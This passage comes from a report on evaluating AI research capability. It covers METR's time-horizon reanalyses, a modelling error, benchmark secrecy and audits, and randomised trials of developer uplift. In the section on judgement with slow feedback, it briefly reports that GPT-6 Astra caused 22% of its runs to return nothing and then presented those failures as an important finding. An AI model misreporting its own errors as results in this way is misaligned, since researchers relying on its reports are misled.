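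A second version also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, treats tasks from the same family as related, and allows repeated runs of a task to resemble each other. If runs were independent, an AI should get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Repeated runs therefore add much less information than their number implies, as the GPT-5 calculation in the section on records of use also suggested.

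To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions predicted better than a straight-line model with a shared slope on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are most affected by the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The new horizons for some of those AIs fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, all three models gave nearly the same curve.

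The reanalysis supports METR's ranking of the models. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR may be measuring general ability on the suite more accurately than it measures time. They don't dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in the calculation. But they caution that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for future tasks longer than those in the suite.

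In the robustness check of 29 November, described in the section on records of use, ErnestScribbler questioned the human times instead, and the growth rate again stayed almost unchanged. It is still unclear whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, because ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to settle it.

Two outside analyses using different methods still found the general trend. This is good evidence that the trend does not come from METR's choice of curve or from ordinary noise in its human times. The analyses provide little evidence about the tasks themselves, because both used METR's tasks and scoring. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times measure what they are meant to measure.

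### The modelling error of March 2026

Sometimes the mistake is in the analysis. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not fit the success curve it was supposed to fit. It had an extra term that penalised steep curves, as METR explained in its March note on modelling. For each model, the code chose the horizon *h* and slope *β* that maximised

$$C\sum_t w_t\Big(S_t\log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

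*S*ₜ is the model's success rate on task *t*, *p*ₜ is the rate the curve predicts, and *w*ₜ is the weight METR gives the task. The sum measures how well the curve fits the results. Subtracting *β*² favors a somewhat flatter curve, even if it fits slightly worse.

This could lengthen a strong model's horizon. In a simplified example, a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon by METR's formula is 4 × 4<sup>1/β</sup> hours, where β is the slope. With a true slope of 1.2, that is 12.7 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 1, the horizon becomes 16 hours, because a flatter curve takes longer to fall from 80% to 50%. But if a weak model solves 20% of four-minute tasks, the same flattening shortens its horizon from 1.26 minutes to 1 minute.

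The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the error had made progress look somewhat faster than it was. The error was small compared with the published uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in both directions.

METR acknowledged that finding one mistake raises the worry of others, and tried about ten alternative curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the published intervals. METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

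The formula, code and data are public, so outsiders can check the correction and see from it how sensitive the longest horizons are. Public code doesn't ensure that anyone finds a mistake quickly, but a mistake in a secret task is much harder to find.

### What the public data cannot reveal

Most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more have measured times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of all tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

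When METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, it found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The errors probably don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because when many estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be those that METR overestimated. METR simulated a correction for this and found that it might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Outsiders can repeat that simulation, but they can't hire people to do the tasks and replace the estimates with measured times.

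Scoring faults are even harder to see, because the data contain only the result. A task that every model fails may be too hard or impossible, and one that every model passes may be easy or have a scoring program that accepts wrong answers. Weak models passing a task that stronger ones fail can raise suspicion, but an impossible task would just look difficult, since every model fails it. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the descriptions alongside the tests, and nobody outside METR can do that for most of METR's tasks.

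Finally, outsiders can't fully tell how METR's choice of tasks affects the results. HCAST contains 189 tasks, of which the original time-horizon suite used 97. In January 2026 METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR may have had good reasons for every change, and it had few harder tasks to choose from. Outsiders can drop tasks from the suite, as abstractapplic did, but without the unused tasks and old versions, they can't recalculate the horizons with tasks added or updates reversed.

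### Private content with a public design

Truong and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, propose a compromise in which evaluators hide a benchmark's content and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for marking an answer correct and the procedure for combining marks into a score. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does measure it.

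Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admission test, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, including for different demographic groups. Outside specialists also review the test. Truong and colleagues note that secrecy has to be stricter for AI, because a person forgets most of the questions but an API can record all of them.

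The argument for secrecy draws on economic theory. In one model, an employer rewards a worker for several kinds of performance but reveals only that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. A risk-averse worker then spreads effort across all the tasks instead of concentrating on the one that pays best. Hiding the weights can work better than any fully open scheme when the worker knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily. By analogy, a developer that doesn't know how an evaluator will weight programming, experiment design and optimisation has less reason to train for only one of them.

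The argument is weaker for METR's suite than for a simple leaderboard. METR publishes its weights, its formula and the result of each run, which Truong and colleagues would count partly as content. If METR had hidden these, Nguyen and Fithian could not have found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and no outsider could have checked the March correction. Hiding them would also add little secrecy, because developers already know that METR tests software and machine learning. For a suite this small, publishing the scoring formula and data seems clearly worth the risk.

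By this standard, METR lacks an equivalent of the studies comparing SAT scores with university grades, which would show how well its scores predict performance in real research. A public design also isn't enough to reveal a broken task, because finding one requires someone who can read the task's content.

### Samples, auditors, fingerprints and retired tasks

The simplest way to show outsiders what the tasks are like is to publish some of them. METR has published 34, but they aren't a representative sample, because they include all of RE-Bench and almost none of the very short SWAA tasks. The private tasks might therefore have many faults even if the public ones had none. A random sample would be more informative, but METR could no longer use those tasks as secret tests.

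An outside auditor could read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the auditor checks 30 of the 194 private tasks at random and finds no faults. If *K* of the 194 are faulty, the probability of missing all of them is

$$\binom{194-K}{30}\Big/\binom{194}{30}$$

With *K* = 17 this is about 5%, so up to about 9% of the private tasks could still be broken. That may be good enough for an average across the suite, but not for the leading models' horizons, which depend mainly on the 31 longest tasks. It would be better to check all of those first, including how METR estimated their lengths.

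The audit would be most convincing if the auditor had no ties to METR or the developers and published the number and type of faults. But each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. That risk seems acceptable for a few auditors, since METR already shows its tasks to baseliners and sends them to developers' servers through APIs.

Hashes could let outsiders verify part of the process without seeing any tasks. Before testing a model, the evaluator would publish a dated list of hashes, one for each task and its scoring program. If it released a task years later, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the task had not changed. The evaluator should add a long random number to each file before hashing it and keep the number secret until the release. Otherwise, a developer that guessed a task's exact text could confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

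Publishing a hash of each task before testing would take little effort and would make it difficult for an evaluator to rewrite a task after seeing the scores. But a hash doesn't show whether the task is sound or has leaked. An evaluator could also publish hashes for 300 tasks and report only the 200 that gave the result it wanted, unless it committed in advance to reporting all of them. Repairs would also complicate the record. METR would have had to publish new hashes for the 53 tasks it updated in January and explain each change.

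Once METR stops using a task, it can publish the instructions, the solution and the scoring program, which hashes don't reveal. Outsiders can then look for faults in scores they have been relying on for years. The value of this check would depend on which tasks METR released. Those it has already dropped may be worse than average, if it dropped them because of faults. METR would lose little by releasing tasks that every leading model now solves, but these are mostly short, and outsiders could infer little from them about the quality of the hard ones.

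To give a fair picture, an evaluator would have to retire a few tasks at random from every range of lengths, including the longest. At the $60 an hour estimated earlier, three human attempts at each of five new eight-hour tasks would cost $7,200, on top of the work of writing them. Scarcity is a bigger problem than money, since five tasks are about a sixth of those at the top of METR's scale. Waiting a year or two before releasing tasks would reduce the loss, because many would probably be too easy for new models by then and no longer worth keeping secret. Developers could still train on the released tasks to get better at similar ones, so an evaluator should avoid releasing a task while close variants are still in use.

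## Field trials: do private suites predict effects on real research?

A suite with sound tasks, correct scores and no leaks can still predict effects on real research poorly, because its tasks may reward skills that matter less outside the test. Researchers can check this by comparing suite results with studies of real work.

### The slowdown of 2025

METR ran a randomised trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

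This seemed to conflict with results from METR's own suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. It was odd that such a capable model would slow anyone down.

Inexperience may be part of the reason. Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, notes that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor before, and suspects that they were still learning to work with AI. The trial was also small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if effects varied between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat could find anything from 55% less time per task to 193% more, with a 66–79% probability of a slowdown. The trial is therefore good evidence about these developers in early 2025 but weak evidence about everyone else. The gap between what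 the developers believed and what METR measured may matter more in the long run, because many later estimates of uplift rely on what people believe.

### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published the raw results with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

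METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If a tenth of all tasks were like that, and AI saved 4% on the rest, the average saving would be about 13%, roughly three times the 4% the trial would detect.

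Paying developers $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made more of them drop out. The time spent on tasks was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

Results from the tasks that remained in the trial offer some support for METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is modest, but AI may have had a larger effect on the tasks that developers held back.

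Private suites face a similar difficulty because their human baselines measure how long people take to complete tasks without AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that most software engineers now depend on AI too much to provide these baselines. If a task took an engineer 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours without AI today, an evaluator who used the new time would record the task as 2.5 times as long and overestimate the time horizons of models that solved it.

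METR listed several ways to improve its trials, including higher pay, shorter experiments and assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. It also considered giving everyone the same task.

### One fixed task, two models

METR tried a version of the last idea in a pilot, published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

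This design lies between a task suite and a field trial. As in a suite, everyone attempts one self-contained problem with a numerical score, and METR can reuse the problem for the next model. People direct the AI and correct its mistakes, as they would in a field trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to refuse to take part. Only active time counts, so it doesn't matter what participants do while an agent runs.

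The pilot can't show how much either model improves on unaided work, because it had no group without AI. It also covers only one task, optimisation, which Opus 4.6 was already unusually good at. A 1.8-fold saving in time also doesn't mean a 1.8-fold better result. Optimisation usually gets harder as the easy gains run out, so Fable 5's users may have finished with a script that was only slightly faster.

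A larger version would need enough people to average out differences in skill. Suppose that participants' times typically vary by a factor of *s* and that *n* people use each model. The 95% interval then extends above and below the estimated speed-up by a factor of

$$\exp\left(1.96\,\ln(s)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\right)$$

The spread between people in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's baselines suggests an *s* of about 2.3. With 16 people per model, the factor is 1.8, so the trial could just distinguish a 1.8-fold speed-up from no difference. Paying each person $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $19,200 per model.

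*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes many short tasks instead. It estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. Using many tasks would show whether a speed-up was specific to one of them.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

In its November assessment of Anthropic, which concerns the whole company's output, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though much of the evidence is redacted. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and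 tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

If this means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation with the estimate of 1.4 gives 1.3. The 1.7 is close to the pilot's 1.8, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the pilot compares two models and the assessment compares a company's pace at two points in time.

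The assessment also depends more on task suites than it seems to. It measures how fast models improve on well-defined tasks, so it can't show whether Anthropic is also making faster progress on problems without clear answers.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users of Opus 4.5 estimated a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, and that all its AI R&D tests were close to saturation. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher whose comments appear in *wunan's shortform*, suspected that the estimates were inflated. In May, METR (2026) tried to make such surveys more informative by asking about speed and value separately. The 349 technical workers surveyed reported a median change in value of 1.4x to 2x, though METR saw reasons to doubt figures this large. The distinction between speed and value matters because AI changes what people choose to do. Making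 a chart in ten minutes instead of a day saves a lot of time, but it adds little value if the person would not otherwise have made the chart.

Thomas Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the amount of code instead, in a July note published by METR (2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In Kwa's model, researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, and AI multiplies the code they write per hour by *g*. If they divide their time as well as possible, the uplift is

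$$U = \left[\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *σ* measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. As *σ* approaches 1, researchers keep the same share of their time for coding, so *g* is 8 and the formula becomes *U* = 8<sup>β</sup>. The uplift is then 2 if coding used to take a third of their time, and 1.5 if it took a fifth. Kwa argued that an uplift above 2 is plausible. The calculation treats each line of code as equally valuable, so it overestimates the uplift if people merge more code but each line is worth less.

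### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do some of its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the output by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it, so the work would have scored zero if graded pass or fail.

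The models may have met the easier requirements, so 65% of Epoch's work isn't necessarily ready for automation. For example, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

The results may also make AI look less useful than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop every task that models master, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

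*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### The results by date

| Period | Models | Suites and benchmarks | Evidence from real or realistic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of its time | 50% horizon of 59 minutes | Developers 19% slower with AI |
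| From August 2025 | GPT-5, later Opus 4.5 | Horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 50 minutes | Tasks 4% and 18% shorter, probably an underestimate |
| First half of 2026 | Opus 4.6, Fable 5 | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6; readings above 16 hours unreliable | People 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 |
| Autumn 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and other Anthropic models | Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks | Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast |
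| October and November 2026 | Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and 6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index | Best score of 65% in October; none met Epoch's standard in November |

Both the suites and the field evidence show that newer models are more useful. They differ on how useful the models are at any given time, most obviously in the first and last rows. The agreement in the fourth row is weaker evidence than the other agreements because the two results overlap. METR notes that its assessment of Anthropic covers the same early version of Mythos 5.2, under the name "Model 3 Early".

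### Automatic scoring and tidy tasks

An automated scorer can check whether code works, but colleagues also have to read and maintain that code. Project maintainers reviewed test-passing changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and would have refused to merge roughly half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

Such a discount would greatly shorten METR's horizons. Opus 4.6 succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take people 1 hour 10 minutes. If maintainers would accept only half of that work, its success rate at this length would fall to 40%, and its 50% horizon would be below 1 hour 10 minutes instead of about 12 hours. This assumes that METR's tasks resemble those in SWE-bench, but some of them have no equivalent of a maintainer's review. Human feedback could also fix many faults, so the discount applies mainly to agents that work alone.

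Suite tasks are also tidier than real ones. In their paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues noted that the tasks don't involve other agents, rarely limit resources or punish a single mistake, and take place in environments that change little unless the agent changes them. On the messier half of the longer tasks, no model in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, as Transformer points out. Models clearly fail more often on messier tasks, but the comparison overstates the effect of messiness if those tasks also take longer.

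### Missing context

In a talk that AI Engineer summarised, Joel Becker of METR also stresses that METR's baseliners know little about the particular task, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial knew their projects well. A task that took the developers two hours might have taken an outsider much longer, and the suite measures task length by outsiders' times.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the slowdown. Suppose a developer first lets AI attempt a task. Prompting, waiting and checking take *c* minutes, and with probability *p* the result saves the *T* minutes that the task would have taken. The average change in time is

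$$\Delta T = c - pT$$

The trial's tasks took about two hours. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, so a two-hour task for a maintainer could be a 10- to 36-hour task on the suite's scale. By the simplified formula *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), a model with a 59-minute horizon would succeed on only 3–9% of such tasks. It would save an average of 3 to 11 minutes per task, and a developer who spent longer than that on the AI would lose time. The measured slowdown of 19%, or about 23 minutes, implies that developers spent 26 to 34 minutes per task on the AI.

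With the same time overhead, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes would make developers between 10% slower and 5% faster. METR's estimates were speedups of 4% and 18%, with intervals that cover most of this range. The suite's results are therefore compatible with the 2025 trial's if context matters as much as METR's comparison suggests. But that comparison uses only one organisation's code, and the calculation ignores cases where AI does only part of a task.

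Missing context is a less convincing explanation for Epoch's results, because Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and the model still produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

### Judgement when feedback is slow

When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Unlike many coding errors, misreading a result doesn't stop the program, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

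Across their tasks, Hong and colleagues found that the models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Models also combined good engineering with poor choices in METR's tests and Epoch's InnovationEval. In the fixed-task pilot, where Fable 5 gave people a large advantage, participants could time the script to find out whether a change had worked.

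Scientists' use of ChatGPT is consistent with this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, whereas suites of AI R&D tasks consist mostly of programming. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and their data can't show how many follow-ups corrected an actual mistake.

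Weak judgement fits the 2026 results better than the other explanations, but no study has isolated the effect of slow feedback. An evaluator could do so by giving two groups of agents the same private task, showing one group its score after every attempt and the other only at the end. If the models depend on quick feedback, the second group should do much worse. The evaluator could also run the same test on people and compare the gaps.

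People who work with AI can supply the judgement it lacks, so a model that fails all of Epoch's tasks on its own can still save a researcher a lot of time.

### The dispute over task realism

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. Witkin objects to the tidiness of the tasks and to how METR measured human times. METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid by the hour, which rewards slow work.

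METR also paid a bonus to the fastest person on each task, which weakens the objection about pay. On a task that took four hours on average, the bonus was worth four hours' pay. Working an extra hour earned one more hour's pay, so it was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With three people per task, an average participant started with about a 33% chance, but someone who expected to lose still had a reason to go slowly.

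Witkin's point about expertise is stronger. METR watched 50 recordings and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay, but it had already acknowledged most of these limits. Its main defence is that the trend matters more than the exact lengths. Even if every length were ten times too long, the same horizons would arrive only 3.3 doublings later, which is about two years at seven months per doubling or just over one year at four months.

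Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length. Suppose that qualified experts would need only one hour for tasks listed at ten hours, but would still need one minute for tasks listed at one minute. Progress from one-minute to ten-hour tasks would then be 5.9 doublings instead of 9.2, and a doubling time of seven months would really be 11 months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that random errors in the human times matter much less than Witkin expected, but it could not test for errors that vary with task length.

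Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for 12 hours, and METR agrees. But the field evidence does not support the claim that the horizons are almost meaningless. Developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up as horizons grew, and people worked faster with Fable 5 than with an older model from the same company. However, two such comparisons are too few to show that suites predict uplift in general.

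Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside organisations track randomised comparisons alongside test scores, although the comparisons take much more effort. METR could do both by repeating its fixed-task experiment with four models and checking whether people work faster with higher-scoring models. If scores and uplift were unrelated, ranking the models by score and by uplift would give the same order only one time in 24. With 16 people per model, the experiment would take 512 hours of work and cost $76,800 at $150 an hour, about half of what METR had spent on human baselines by May 2025. Because an exact match on one optimisation task might not carry over to other research, METR would ideally repeat the experiment on a task that requires more judgement.
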